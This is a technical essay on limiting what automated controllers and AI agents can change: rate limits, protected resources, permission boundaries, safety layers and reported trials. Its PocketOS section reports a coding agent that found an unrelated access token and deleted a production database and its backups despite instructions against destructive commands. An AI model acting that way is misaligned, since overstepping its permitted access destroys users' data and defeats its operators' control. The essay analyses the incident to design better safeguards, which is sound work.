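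Reddit suddenly lost about a third of its servers. The slides for the talk *Reddit's Architecture* (Williams, 2017) say that hundreds were lost, including many cache servers, which keep frequently used data in memory. The replacements started with empty caches, and the databases could not handle the extra reads. The Register (2016) reported that the site was down for over an hour and did not run normally until three hours after the outage began. Reddit then designed a new autoscaler that will not act on too many servers at once.

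A lower bound on the requested number of servers might not have prevented this, because an autoscaler that replaces unhealthy servers can terminate a third of them without changing the number it requests. The web service's limit of 2 removals a minute therefore has to apply to every server removed, whatever the reason. If a server has failed, the gateway can immediately stop sending it requests, and the server can be deleted later.

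### Limits that are too tight or out of date

A maximum based on normal peak load can block recovery from an outage, when users retry failed requests and delayed work arrives all at once. If the web service comes back to a load of 5,000 requests a second, 40 servers will fail a fifth of the requests, and many of those users will try again. The owner could prepare a second set of limits for emergencies, with up to 50 servers and at most 8 connections each, which keeps the maximum at 400 connections. A named person, not the controller, should be able to switch to this set, and must lower the connections per server (c) before raising the number of servers (n).

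Operators also need to know when a limit is restricting the controller. Google Cloud shows which limit constrained each change of size, and displays a warning when a group has reached its maximum size but needs to be larger to handle the load. The Kubernetes autoscaler has a similar status condition called ScalingLimited, described in Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot horizontal Pod autoscaling*. Gardener recommends alerts both for runaway growth and for real load approaching the practical maximum.

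Limits also become outdated when the system changes. Suppose a new release of the web service does more work for each request, so that a server can handle only 80 requests a second. The highest load now needs 50 servers instead of 40, and the minimum needed to cover a sudden rise goes from 8 to 10, so both limits are too low. If the owner records how each limit was calculated, a load test before each release can show which limits need updating.

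An old setting can also override the controller. A Kubernetes service's configuration file may still contain the number of copies that someone chose before turning on autoscaling. Each time an engineer applies the file, even to change something unrelated, Kubernetes resets the service to that number. Carelessly deleting the line that sets the number can be worse, because the number then defaults to 1 and Kubernetes begins to shut down the other copies. The Kubernetes documentation explains how to remove the line without causing this.

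## Keeping resources out of the controller's reach

Bounds and rate limits are suitable for settings that the controller has to change, but not for the database's backups, because the controller should not delete any of them. Backups should be protected resources, which means that the controller cannot change them, delete them or use them up.

From strongest to weakest, the four ways to protect a resource are to give the controller no command that names it, have a separate authority deny the command, reserve a minimum amount that nobody else may draw on, and require a second party's approval. The first is strongest because the controller cannot mistakenly run a command that does not exist. Approval is weakest because it protects the resource only if the person who gives it is paying attention.

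### Leaving the resource out of the command set

The web service's gateway accepts only a pair of numbers, (n, c). No pair of numbers refers to a backup, so a false reading, a badly designed reward or a random probe cannot produce a request to delete one. A gateway that accepted free text and searched it for forbidden words would be much weaker, because its designer would have to foresee every way of writing the forbidden command.

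OtterTune, a commercial service that tuned databases with machine learning, used this kind of protection. Its co-founder Van Aken (2021), in *How to prevent machine learning from wrecking your database*, sorts a database's settings into three types. Resource settings determine how much memory or how many workers a task gets. Policy settings determine how the database carries out a task, and location settings hold file paths and network ports. OtterTune tuned most resource and policy settings but no location settings. It also kept its learner away from a few settings that could cost the customer data:

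| Database | Setting | What it does | Risk of turning it off or relaxing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | fsync | Makes sure updates physically reach the disk | Unrecoverable corruption after a power failure or crash |
| PostgreSQL | full_page_writes | Logs a full copy of a disk page at its first change after each checkpoint, a regular save of all changes | Unrecoverable or silent corruption after a system failure |
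| MySQL | innodb_doublewrite | Writes each page twice, so that one good copy survives an interrupted write | Damaged pages after a crash |
| MySQL | innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit | Controls whether the log reaches the disk at every commit | Lost transactions after a crash |

The learner measures speed, so it keeps changes that turn these settings off. With fsync on, the database waits for the disk before it confirms that it has saved a customer's order. Turning fsync off lets the database confirm without waiting, so each transaction finishes sooner and the same machine completes more of them per second.

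The harm appears only when the machine fails. Suppose each trial lasts five minutes and the machine crashes once in two years. Only about one trial in 210,000 would include a crash, and even then the learner would record a few minutes of poor performance, not the missing orders. More training would not fix this. Van Aken believes the algorithm cannot measure how harmful losing data would be, so a person has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

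For the settings it did tune, OtterTune collected information about the customer's hardware and calculated a range from the amount of each resource available. It also limited some policy settings, such as timeouts that are safe only within a certain range. Customers could change both the list of settings and the ranges.

Van Aken gives no formula, but a calculation for the web service's database might go as follows. The machine has 64 GB of memory. The owner sets aside 4 GB for the operating system and caps the database's main cache at 40 GB, which leaves 20 GB for queries. PostgreSQL's work_mem setting determines how much memory one sort may use before it spills to disk. If all 400 connections run a sort at once, each can have 20,000 MB ÷ 400 = 50 MB. If queries often run two sorts at a time, the upper limit should be 25 MB. This limit depends on the number of connections as well as the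 hardware, so somebody has to recalculate it whenever that number changes.

### Denying the command through a separate authority

A cloud provider's interface includes commands to delete disks and databases because some customers need them. If the controller has to use that interface, a separate authority can refuse those commands when they come from the controller's account.

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes one way to keep resources out of a controller's reach on Amazon's cloud. An administrator sets a permissions boundary on the controller's account, which can then take an action only if both the boundary and its ordinary permissions allow it. If the administrator later gives the controller full access by mistake, the boundary still applies. The administrator can also block the account from editing or removing its own boundary.

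The boundary should explicitly deny access to each protected resource, because leaving the resource out is not always enough. In AWS's example, a user's boundary denies him access to a store of log files but does not mention stored secrets. If someone then attaches a policy granting him access to the log store and another to a secret, he still cannot write to the log store, but he can read the secret, which could be a password to something more important.

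A controller that can create accounts could also get around the limits on its own access. AWS describes an employee who is not allowed to read certain files but can create a user with access to them. A controller should therefore not be allowed to create accounts or grant rights.

On Microsoft's Azure cloud, an administrator can attach a lock to a resource. According to Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure*, a deletion lock applies to every user, whatever their permissions. Anyone with the Owner or User Access Administrator role can remove the lock, so the controller must not have either role.

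The lock also does not prevent every deletion. It blocks commands that manage a resource but not commands that work on the data inside. A lock on a database server prevents anyone from deleting the server, but a user can still delete all the data in it. For a shared folder in a locked storage account, one deletion command fails and another succeeds because they go to different addresses. Microsoft also describes a locked group of resources that nobody can delete directly, but that is deleted when someone deletes the service it belongs to. An engineer who relies on a lock should try every way of deleting the resource or its data on a test copy.

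### Reserving a floor

A controller can exhaust a resource without deleting anything. The remedy is a floor, an amount that the system reserves for one user. A floor restricts every program that shares the resource, unlike the web service's lower bound of 8 servers, which restricts only the requests that pass through its gateway.

Linux can reserve memory this way for a group of processes, using a setting called memory.min (*Control Group v2*, Linux kernel documentation). The kernel never takes memory back from a group that is using no more than its minimum. If there is no other memory to reclaim, the kernel kills a process to free some, and memory.min alone does not prevent it from killing one in the protected group.

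The protection a floor gives also depends on the floors of the groups above it. Suppose a database and a reporting job each have a floor of 6 GB but belong to a larger group whose floor is 8 GB. When both use their full 6 GB, the kernel protects only 4 GB for each. The designer has to check, at every level, that the floors within a group don't add up to more than the group's own floor.

A Kubernetes disruption budget sets how many copies of a service must stay available while other software evicts them, for instance to empty a machine for maintenance. Kubernetes blocks any eviction that would break the budget. The budget does not apply when a program deletes a copy directly or when an autoscaler lowers the requested number of copies. The budget would protect the web service from careless maintenance, but the controller would still need its lower bound.

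Some of the database's connections also need to be reserved for programs other than the web servers. If the web servers hold all 400, the nightly backup program cannot connect, and the controller has prevented a backup even though none of its commands referred to one. The owner could raise the database's total to 410 and cap the web service's account at 400. That leaves ten connections for the backup program and the administrators, and the limit on n × c stays the same.

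### Requiring a second party's approval

Requiring approval suits actions that are occasionally necessary but impossible to undo, such as deleting a retired database. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) proposes a system that blocks irreversible actions by default. An operator can authorise one only out of band, through a channel the controller does not use. Without a separate channel, a controller that can send requests with an administrator's login could approve its own irreversible actions.

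The web service's controller acts 1,440 times a day, so nobody could approve each ordinary action. Even if only rare actions need approval, people who have approved fifty harmless requests may not read the next one closely. Each request should list everything the action would destroy, and each approval should cover only that action and then expire.

### The PocketOS deletion

A controller may be able to reach resources that its intended commands don't affect. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. Cursor was not a resource controller, but any controller that can read files and send network requests could do the same.

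*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how an agent ran into a mismatched credential during a routine task in a test environment. The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. A single request, which took nine seconds, erased the production database and the backups attached to it. The most recent backup Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars.

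The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Such an explanation is weak evidence of the cause because the model produces it after the event.

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the token and the command but differs on how far the customer could have limited the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that this token had the broadest of several available scopes, but concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token. Even a narrower token might not have saved the database. Railway's workspace and project tokens are limited only in where they work, so one created to manage the production service's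 domains might still have been able to delete that service's volume. Crane asks for tokens that are also limited to specific operations.

The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane, quoting Railway's documentation, says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable, but that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

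Smith (2026), in a later retelling titled *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent used an AWS key. Both first-hand accounts contradict this, and both reproduce the request, which went to Railway's address.

The incident also shows the limits of a fixed command set. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens and predefined tools, and writes that these tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But the PocketOS agent bypassed the routes Railway had designed for agents and called the general interface with a token it had found. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the general interface did not do so until Railway changed it after the incident.

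A backup in a different volume would still be lost if the whole account were lost. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra*, UniSuper avoided losing its data only because it had a backup with another provider.

### Tracing indirect reach

A designer can look for such routes before the controller runs:

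1. List the protected resources and everything each one needs to be useful. A backup needs the key that decrypts it and the program that makes it.
2. List every credential the controller's process can read, including those in files, environment variables and secret stores. Look up what each one permits, whatever its label or original purpose.
3. For every command those credentials permit, find out what else the system deletes or changes as a result. If the documentation is unclear, run the command on a copy in a separate account.
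4. Find every pool that a protected resource shares with something the controller can change, such as memory, disk space or connections. Work out what happens if the controller's side takes as much as it can.
5. If any of these commands can read a secret, create an account or change a permission, add what it makes available to the lists and repeat from step 2 until nothing new appears.

Applied to the web service's backups, the procedure might find these routes:

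| Route | How the controller could harm the backups | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A credential found elsewhere | A deployment script on the same machine contains a key that can delete storage volumes | Move the script to another machine and replace the key with one that cannot delete volumes |
| A cascading deletion | Removing a server also deletes its disk, and one server's disk holds the encryption key for the backups | Store the encryption key in a separate account |
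| A backup stored with the original | Deleting the database's volume also deletes its backups | Keep a copy with another provider |
| A shared dependency | The web servers write their logs to the disk that stores new backups | Give the backups their own disk |

A disk shared by server logs and backups could fill up even if the controller kept within all its limits. If each server writes 1 GB of logs an hour and the disk has 2,000 GB free, 40 servers fill it in about two days, and 8 servers fill it in about ten. After that the backup program has nowhere to write, although the website may run normally for months.

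Software can find some of these dependencies automatically. Bindschaedler infers them from traces, records of the calls services make to one another while handling requests. In traces from Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of 8 services and in one case 177. On a test application with known dependencies, the method found 94% of them and reported no false ones. But when software records only half the requests, 46% of the links between services are visible. Call traces also do not show a key in a file or a shared disk, so an engineer still has to look for those by hand.

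### Tests of typed commands and isolation

Two groups of experiments in 2026 tested agents with typed commands, a fixed set whose inputs software can check. Bindschaedler's experiments concern microreboot, which restarts only the failed part of an application. In modern applications, restarting one service can disrupt many others that call it, and an agent with unrestricted tools may restart the wrong service.

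In Bindschaedler's system, three agents built on the language model GPT-4 diagnose a fault, plan a repair and review the plan. The plan can contain only seven commands, none of which can delete a database table: restart a service, drain its traffic, restore its traffic, cut off a failing dependency, limit the request rate, change the number of copies, and return to an earlier configuration. A small trusted program checks that each command applies to a service involved in the fault, then carries out the plan.

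A repair counted as harmful if it made response times or error rates more than 10% worse for over 30 seconds.

| Commands available to the agents | Harmful repairs in simulation (100 incidents each) | Harmful repairs on a running test application |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted command-line tools | 77% | 90% of 30 incidents |
| Seven typed commands | 24% | None in 30 |
| Seven typed commands and a reviewing agent | 4% | None in 50 |

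The zeros come from small samples, and no harm in 30 incidents is still compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The simulation deliberately used pessimistic assumptions about how disruption spreads, which may explain why typed commands caused more harm there than in the running application. The simulation's 24% is still a useful warning, because an agent can do damage with permitted commands, such as by restarting a service that many others need. Bindschaedler also assumes that agents make mistakes but are not malicious, and does not defend against hidden instructions in the text they read.

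In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) compared interfaces for agents that configure networks, keeping the model, task and step budget the same. They used an emulated network of about 25 nodes, filled with the services of many customers. In one task, the agent had to add two sites to a customer's 25-site network, move two and remove one. It failed all six attempts with a raw command line, though it got about 85% of the connections right each time, and succeeded in all six when it could make a typed request for the whole service. The successful attempts took 3 steps and about 42,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), while the failed ones ran out of steps at 40 and used about 375,000 tokens.

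When the researchers injected packet loss and isolated some nodes, the typed interface succeeded in all four attempts on a simpler task, and the raw command line succeeded in none. They caution that the typed interface sent its commands through a channel that the faults did not affect, so the types alone may not explain the difference.

No agent damaged another tenant's service, whichever interface it used. Bracciale and colleagues say this is because agents that got stuck gave up without breaking anything else, and because the network kept each tenant's routes in a separate table, so a mistake in one could not spread to another. They also tested a list of forbidden destructive commands, which made no difference because there was no damage to prevent. Agents used the raw command line in only 30 runs across all the tasks, so its true rate of damage could still be as high as about 10%.

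Unrestricted agents therefore did harm in 90% of Bindschaedler's incidents on the test application but in none of these. The two studies counted harm differently, since Bindschaedler included harm to the application under repair and Bracciale and colleagues looked only at other tenants. The systems also differed, because services in one application depend on one another, while the tenants shared almost nothing that an agent could break. Isolation works even if the agent is poor at its job, so a designer should use it wherever resources can be kept separate. Typed commands are more useful within an application, where some sharing is unavoidable.

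### The cost of protection

Preventing a controller from changing a resource also prevents it from repairing that resource. Microsoft lists several ways locks can interfere with ordinary work. A read-only lock on a group of resources prevents anyone from restarting a virtual machine in that group. A deletion lock can stop an autoscaler from removing idle machines, so the customer keeps paying for them. A deletion lock can also make backups fail, because the backup service keeps at most 18 restore points and cannot delete old ones to make room.

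The web service's controller has no command for restarting the database. Suppose the database freezes three times a year and an engineer takes 30 minutes to respond each time, causing 90 minutes of downtime a year. If the controller could restart it in one minute but also restarted it needlessly once a month, the total would be 15 minutes. The owner might reasonably add a restart command limited to one use an hour if the database recovers cleanly from a restart, but no saving in downtime would justify a command to delete the backups.

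Repair commands should be as narrow as the repair allows. The controller could have a command that creates a backup but none that deletes or overwrites one. Only a separate program would hold the credential for deleting backups, and it would remove old ones after a fixed period. It should always keep the last few good backups, however old, in case the program that makes new ones has stopped working.

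A fixed set of commands will also leave out some repairs that nobody foresaw. For this reason, Bracciale and colleagues expect a raw command line to do better on some tasks, such as fine-tuning how a network chooses its routes. In Bindschaedler's system, an organisation can add a command if it specifies how to undo or retry the action and which resources the command locks while it runs. A repair that engineers keep making by hand is a good candidate for a new command, but the designer should first check which resources the command could affect indirectly.

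## Correcting a proposed action before it is carried out

When a proposed action would break a limit, the gateway can refuse it, but then the old settings stay in place, and they may be wrong too. Suppose the web service is running 20 servers with 20 connections each, the load is rising, and the controller proposes 30 servers with 20 connections each. The gateway can't allow this because it would take 600 connections. But if the gateway only refuses, the service still has 20 servers when the load passes 2,000 requests a second. It would be better to carry out an action close to the proposal. Clamping does this for a single setting. For a limit on n × c, the gateway could lower n, c or both, so it needs a method for choosing.

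### Masking, replacement, projection and sampling

Masking removes forbidden actions before the controller chooses. The web service has 693 possible pairs (n, c), with n from 8 to 40 and c from 5 to 25, and a mask for the 400-connection limit removes 250 of them. A learned policy often gives each action a probability, so the software sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and scales up the rest to sum to 100%. If the policy gives 50% to (25, 20), 30% to (20, 20) and 20% to (24, 16), the mask removes the first pair, which needs 500 connections, and the others rise to 60% and 40%.

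This works well when there are few possible actions, because the software has to check every one at every step. The chiller plants that Luo and colleagues controlled had 12 settings, and even a coarse list of the possible actions had about 10 million combinations.

Software can let the controller choose any action and correct a forbidden choice before it is carried out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways to do this. Replacement swaps the forbidden action for a safe one, either drawn at random or taken from a trusted rule. Projection swaps it for the nearest allowed action, which requires a measure of distance between actions that is hard to define for on-off commands.

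The chiller-plant controller instead sampled many candidate actions, discarded those predicted to break a limit, and chose from the rest. This method doesn't need a formula for the allowed region, but it depends on the predictions and may never generate the best action.

The choice of method also affects which actions a learner tries. Krasowski and colleagues note that projection moves forbidden proposals to the edge of the allowed region, so the learner tries actions there far more often than actions inside it. Random replacement spreads the extra trials evenly over the allowed actions, and masking leaves the learner's exploration strategy unchanged. In their simulations of a pendulum and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), all three methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Random replacement would still be a poor choice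 for the live web service, because it could remove servers while the load is rising.

### A safety layer with a closed-form solution

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a projection, called a safety layer, for outcomes such as temperature, where no exact formula links the action to the limit. The safety layer combines a learned prediction with a correction that takes a few lines of arithmetic.

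Let m be the current measurement, d its upper limit, and a the action, written as a list of numbers. The model predicts that the next measurement will be

m + g·a,

where g·a means g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + …, and each number in g is the sensitivity of the measurement to one setting. A small neural network calculates g from the current state. The sensitivities can therefore change from step to step, but within one step the prediction is linear in the action. Dalal and colleagues trained the network on recorded steps by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and actual measurements.

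Given a proposal p, the layer looks for the closest action a that satisfies m + g·a ≤ d. If p already does, nothing changes. Otherwise, any correction has one part along the direction of g and another at right angles to it. The part at right angles makes the correction longer without changing g·a, so the shortest correction has none. The answer must therefore have the form a = p − λg. The shortest correction also stops as soon as the prediction reaches the limit:

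m + g·p − λ(g·g) = d

λ = (m + g·p − d) ÷ (g·g).

A negative λ means the proposal was within the limit, so the layer uses zero instead. If there are several limits, it calculates a λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ.

The solution assumes that the measurement responds almost linearly to the action and within about one step, that some allowed action exists, and that at most one limit forces a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues considered the last assumption reasonable for an object avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is the closest.

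The layer was tested on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. With the layer, learners never broke a limit in ten repetitions of each task. Learners that were instead penalized in the reward for getting too close to a wall still committed many violations, regardless of the distance at which the penalty started. The layer also had some room for error because it began correcting before the object reached the wall.

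The count of zero violations excludes data collection. To train the model, Dalal and colleagues first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending any episode that broke a limit. The owner of a web service could do this on a test copy but not on the live system.

### The safety layer in the web service

The gateway can multiply n by c exactly, so it doesn't need a learned model for the database's limit. The product is still a useful test of the method because the right answer is easy to check. For now, this example ignores the limit of 4 added servers a minute.

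Write the action as a change, (Δn, Δc), from the current setting of (20, 20). The measurement m is 400 connections. One more server adds 20 connections, and so does one more connection on every server, so g is (20, 20). The predicted total is

400 + 20Δn + 20Δc.

This stays within 400 only if Δn + Δc ≤ 0, which is the same as n + c ≤ 40. The proposal of (30, 20) is a change of (10, 0), so

λ = (400 + 200 − 400) ÷ (20² + 20²) = 0.25.

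The layer subtracts 0.25 × 20 = 5 from each setting and gets (25, 15). That takes 375 connections, so it is safe.

The same line excludes (40, 10), which uses exactly 400 connections and is the setting the service needs at its highest load. The layer predicts 600 connections for it and changes it to (35, 5), which can handle only 3,500 of the 4,000 requests a second. The line allows 378 of the 443 safe settings, compared with 216 for the best separate bounds, but it excludes every setting with more than 35 servers.

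Recalculating the line at every step largely solves this. If the gateway adds 4 servers a minute and the controller keeps proposing (40, 10), the service goes to (24, 10), then (28, 10), and reaches (40, 10) after five minutes, because each new line allows the next step. A layer that kept the line calculated at (20, 20) would never let the service exceed 35 servers.

The line can also allow too many connections. Suppose 16 servers have 15 connections each, for a total of 240, and the controller proposes (20, 21). The layer predicts 240 + 4 × 15 + 6 × 16 = 396 connections and allows the proposal. The true total is 420, because the prediction leaves out the 6 extra connections on each of the 4 new servers. If c could rise by at most 2 a minute, this error could not exceed 8, and setting the layer's limit at 392 would compensate for it.

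Another problem is that the formula for "nearest" counts a change of one server the same as a change of one connection per server, although the two affect users differently. If the load is about to reach 3,000 requests a second, cutting the proposal from 30 servers to 25 makes a sixth of the requests fail. Cutting only the connections, to (30, 13), makes responses slower but keeps enough servers. A designer can give changes in n more weight in the distance. With a weight of 9 on the squared change in n and 1 on the squared change in c, the layer changes (30, 20) to (29, 11).

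Projection causes the same difficulty for a learner as clamping, because (27, 17), (30, 20) and (35, 25) all become (25, 15) and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with a projection. In the first, the learner treats the projection as part of the system it controls, while in the second, the training calculation passes through the projection. Correcting different proposals to the same action harmed the second method more, but with suitable penalties it could match or outperform the first.

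The analysis by Markgraf and colleagues assumes that the allowed region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two allowed actions stays inside it. Without this, a proposal may have two nearest allowed actions. The web service's true region is not convex, because it includes (16, 25) and (40, 10) but not the point halfway between them, (28, 17.5), which would take 490 connections. They consider the assumption mild because designers usually work with a convex region inside the true one. For the web service, that smaller region leaves out the setting for peak load.

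### Several limits at once

The assumption of one active limit fails once the limit of 4 additions a minute applies again. From (20, 20), the proposal of (30, 20) breaks both that limit and the connection limit. The formula gives λ = 6 for the rate limit and λ = 0.25 for the connection limit. It applies only the correction with the larger λ, which produces (24, 20), and the database refuses 80 of the 480 connections.

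Applying the limits one after another can also fail. Suppose the load is low and the controller proposes moving from (20, 20) to (15, 25). This takes 375 connections, so the safety layer doesn't change it. The limit of 2 removals a minute then raises n to 18, which brings the total to 18 × 25 = 450 and exceeds the connection limit. The gateway has to apply both limits in a single calculation, which gives (18, 22) and 396 connections.

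*CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) corrects proposed actions for a simulated quadrotor with five limits and three adjustable torques. At most three independent limits can be active at once, so there are 26 possible combinations, including none. The software solves the problem for each combination and, among the answers that satisfy all five limits, keeps the one nearest to the proposed action. Systems with many more limits need a general-purpose solver, because the number of combinations grows quickly.

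Even an exact solution can let the system break a limit if the model is inaccurate. When the quadrotor started far from its path, the software found a correction that satisfied all the limits in the model at every step, but the quadrotor still tilted as far as 99.9 degrees, against a limit of 60.

### Scaling actions down

Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, shrink risky actions instead of projecting them. A second neural network multiplies each number in the action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1. For a single setting, training minimises

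βQ − κ log ρ,

where Q is the predicted future cost of violations, and β and κ set the balance. The second term grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, which keeps the network from simply stopping the controller.

The method learns from experience and needs no prior model of the system. In simulated robots with a speed limit, it reduced total violations by a factor of up to 126 compared with earlier methods, but in one experiment the total still reached 412 after a million training steps.

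Scaling down an action works for harms that grow with the size of the action, such as excessive speed, but in the web service a smaller action can be more dangerous. If the load rises by two servers' worth a minute and the network scales an addition of 4 servers down to 1, the service falls one server further behind every minute.

Cesareo and colleagues found the same problem when they tested a simpler rule that scaled down the quadrotor's torques. When the drone was far off course, the scaling factor fell towards zero just as the drone needed the most torque to recover. In the worst case, the drone turned upside down. On a circular path not used in training, its average error was 57 centimetres with this rule, 17 with no protection, and 4 when a single calculation applied all the limits.

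### The commercial cooling trials

The trials that Luo and colleagues ran for DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building-equipment company, are among the few live tests of these corrections on real equipment. Their controller used sampling. Every day it retrained ten neural networks on the data collected so far. The networks had the same design but different starting weights, and they received the data in different orders. Every five minutes the controller then went through these steps:

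1. Generate candidate actions one setting at a time, dropping any combination that already broke one of the 59 action constraints. Most candidates were close to the current settings and a few were further away.
2. Use the ten networks to predict each candidate's energy use and its effect on the 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes.
3. Discard every candidate for which the average prediction plus the spread among the networks exceeded an upper limit.
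4. In 95% of cases, choose the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use plus spread. In the other 5%, choose at random, favouring candidates that might save energy but whose results were uncertain.

For example, suppose a water temperature must stay below 45°F. The controller accepts a candidate action with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a spread of 0.5°F, because their sum is 44.7°F. If the spread were 1.1°F, the sum would be 45.3°F and the controller would discard the action. The spread measures how much the networks disagree, not the probability of breaking the limit. If all ten networks learned the same error from the same data, the spread will be small even though the prediction is wrong.

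Hand-written rules made the two-hour decision of how many chillers to run, and the learned controller then chose the remaining settings.

During each three-month trial, the learned controller and Trane's hand-written rules ran the plant on alternate days, so that both ran under similar weather and demand. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so savings at an ordinary plant might be larger than the 9% and 13% measured at these two sites. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the controller saved less when the weather was hot and the load high.

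Luo and colleagues report how well the controller kept measurements within their limits for only one of the trials. In that trial, it did about as well as the hand-written rules. Both sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too tight, and the team revised those limits with Trane. The results are good evidence that the controller saved energy without noticeably worse control. They do not show how much the test in step 3 contributed, because the trials were too short to run the controller without it.

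*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trials as two field experiments, not a broad rollout. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites later savings of 14–21% from a learned controller in a working data centre. But the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. It also describes a controller that first learned to imitate existing control and then had its actions corrected, which led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties in the reward did.

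### Constraints that left no allowed action

At some steps in the cooling trials, Luo and colleagues found that the controller produced no action because their filters had removed every candidate. At those steps, the plant ran on the hand-written rules instead. The building managers had never had to write down their constraints so precisely before, and some of the values they chose conflicted. The team identified the conflicting constraints and changed them with Trane.

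Constraints that leave only a few poor actions are harder to notice than an empty list of allowed actions because they cause no error. The team found such constraints by comparing the controller's decisions with those of the hand-written rules. In several cases, the controller would have chosen the same action as the rules, but its constraints blocked that action, so the team relaxed those constraints.

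The web service can usually keep its current settings under its normal limits, so conflicts are most likely when a limit changes. Suppose the load is 2,800 requests a second, 36 servers are running, and maintenance cuts the database's limit to 150 connections. The spare-capacity rule requires all 36 servers, and each must keep at least 5 connections. Together they need at least 180, so no action satisfies every limit.

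The owner has to decide in advance which limit should give way. The gateway could keep all 36 servers and let the database refuse 30 connections, or it could cut immediately to 30 servers with 5 connections each. Those 30 servers could carry the current load, but they would have room for only one minute of growth at its fastest rate. A designer can look for such conflicts by having software try every load and setting under both normal limits and those that would apply during maintenance or a failure.

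Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, let the calculation itself relax the limits. They extended the safety layer to several active limits and gave each limit i a slack εᵢ, the amount by which the action may exceed it. The layer then minimises

‖a − p‖² + w(ε₁ + ε₂ + …)

subject to mᵢ + gᵢ·a ≤ dᵢ + εᵢ, with no slack below zero. If the weight w is large enough, the answer is the same as with strict limits whenever those can be met. When they cannot, the layer still returns an action, and the high weight keeps the excess small. In the web service, the owner could give the connection limit a larger weight than the spare-capacity rule.

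They tested this with three simulated agents that had to reach targets without colliding. Under normal conditions, neither the strict version nor the version with slack led to any collisions. They then made the task harder in two ways.

| Condition | Episodes with no allowed correction under strict limits | Collisions in training, no safety layer | Collisions, strict limits | Collisions, limits with slack |
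|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starting positions | 20.9% | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Random disturbances | 56.7% | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |

Slack prevented about 98% of the collisions but not all of them, so a limit that must never give way needs separate enforcement.

Software needs a default action for when its calculation fails. Cesareo and colleagues' software would send on the original proposal, restricted only by the motors' physical limits, although this never happened in their tests. That would be a bad default for the web service, because the gateway would pass on an action it had just found to be unsafe. Handing over to a simple trusted rule, as the cooling system did, is safer.

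In some cases, correcting the proposed action cannot prevent a violation. The building controller in *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) largely kept temperatures within a comfortable range, except when its control was already at its limit. To avoid those exceptions, the controller would have had to look several steps ahead and act earlier.

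### Models that ignored the action

Luo and colleagues also found that their networks often ignored the proposed action and predicted from the state alone. The early training data came from the hand-written rules, which kept many settings the same throughout. A network could therefore predict that data well without learning what the settings did.

Such a model makes the test on predictions useless. If it predicts the same temperature for every candidate, they all pass or all fail.

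The usual measure of prediction error did not reveal the problem, so the team changed one setting at a time and checked whether the prediction changed as expected. For example, one plant used less energy with one chiller than with two at a low load, but more at a high load. Early models' predictions did not change with the number of chillers. The team built a few dozen tests from relationships like this one, which they had confirmed with cooling experts and past data. The combined score on these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

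To repair the models, the team based each group of predictions only on the settings that directly affected it and a few relevant measurements, keeping 50 of the 176 available measurements in total. This sometimes increased ordinary prediction error, which the team accepted. Dalal and colleagues had seen a similar conflict when data from runs that repeated a single random action gave more accurate predictions but a worse safety layer.

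Some relationships were still missing, such as the effect of the number of condenser pumps on energy use. The team then discarded the data from the hand-written rules and trained only on data from the learned controller. This left about a tenth as much data as they discarded, but the learned controller had tried a wider range of actions.

The web service could easily have the same problem. If its old controller always ran load ÷ 100 + 8 servers, the owner cannot use the logs to separate the effect of the number of servers from that of the load. Before using a model of response time, the owner should check what it predicts when the load stays at 2,000 requests a second and the number of servers, n, drops from 28 to 21. If the predicted response time barely changes, a load test on a copy of the service can show whether the model is right.

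## Shields that look several steps ahead

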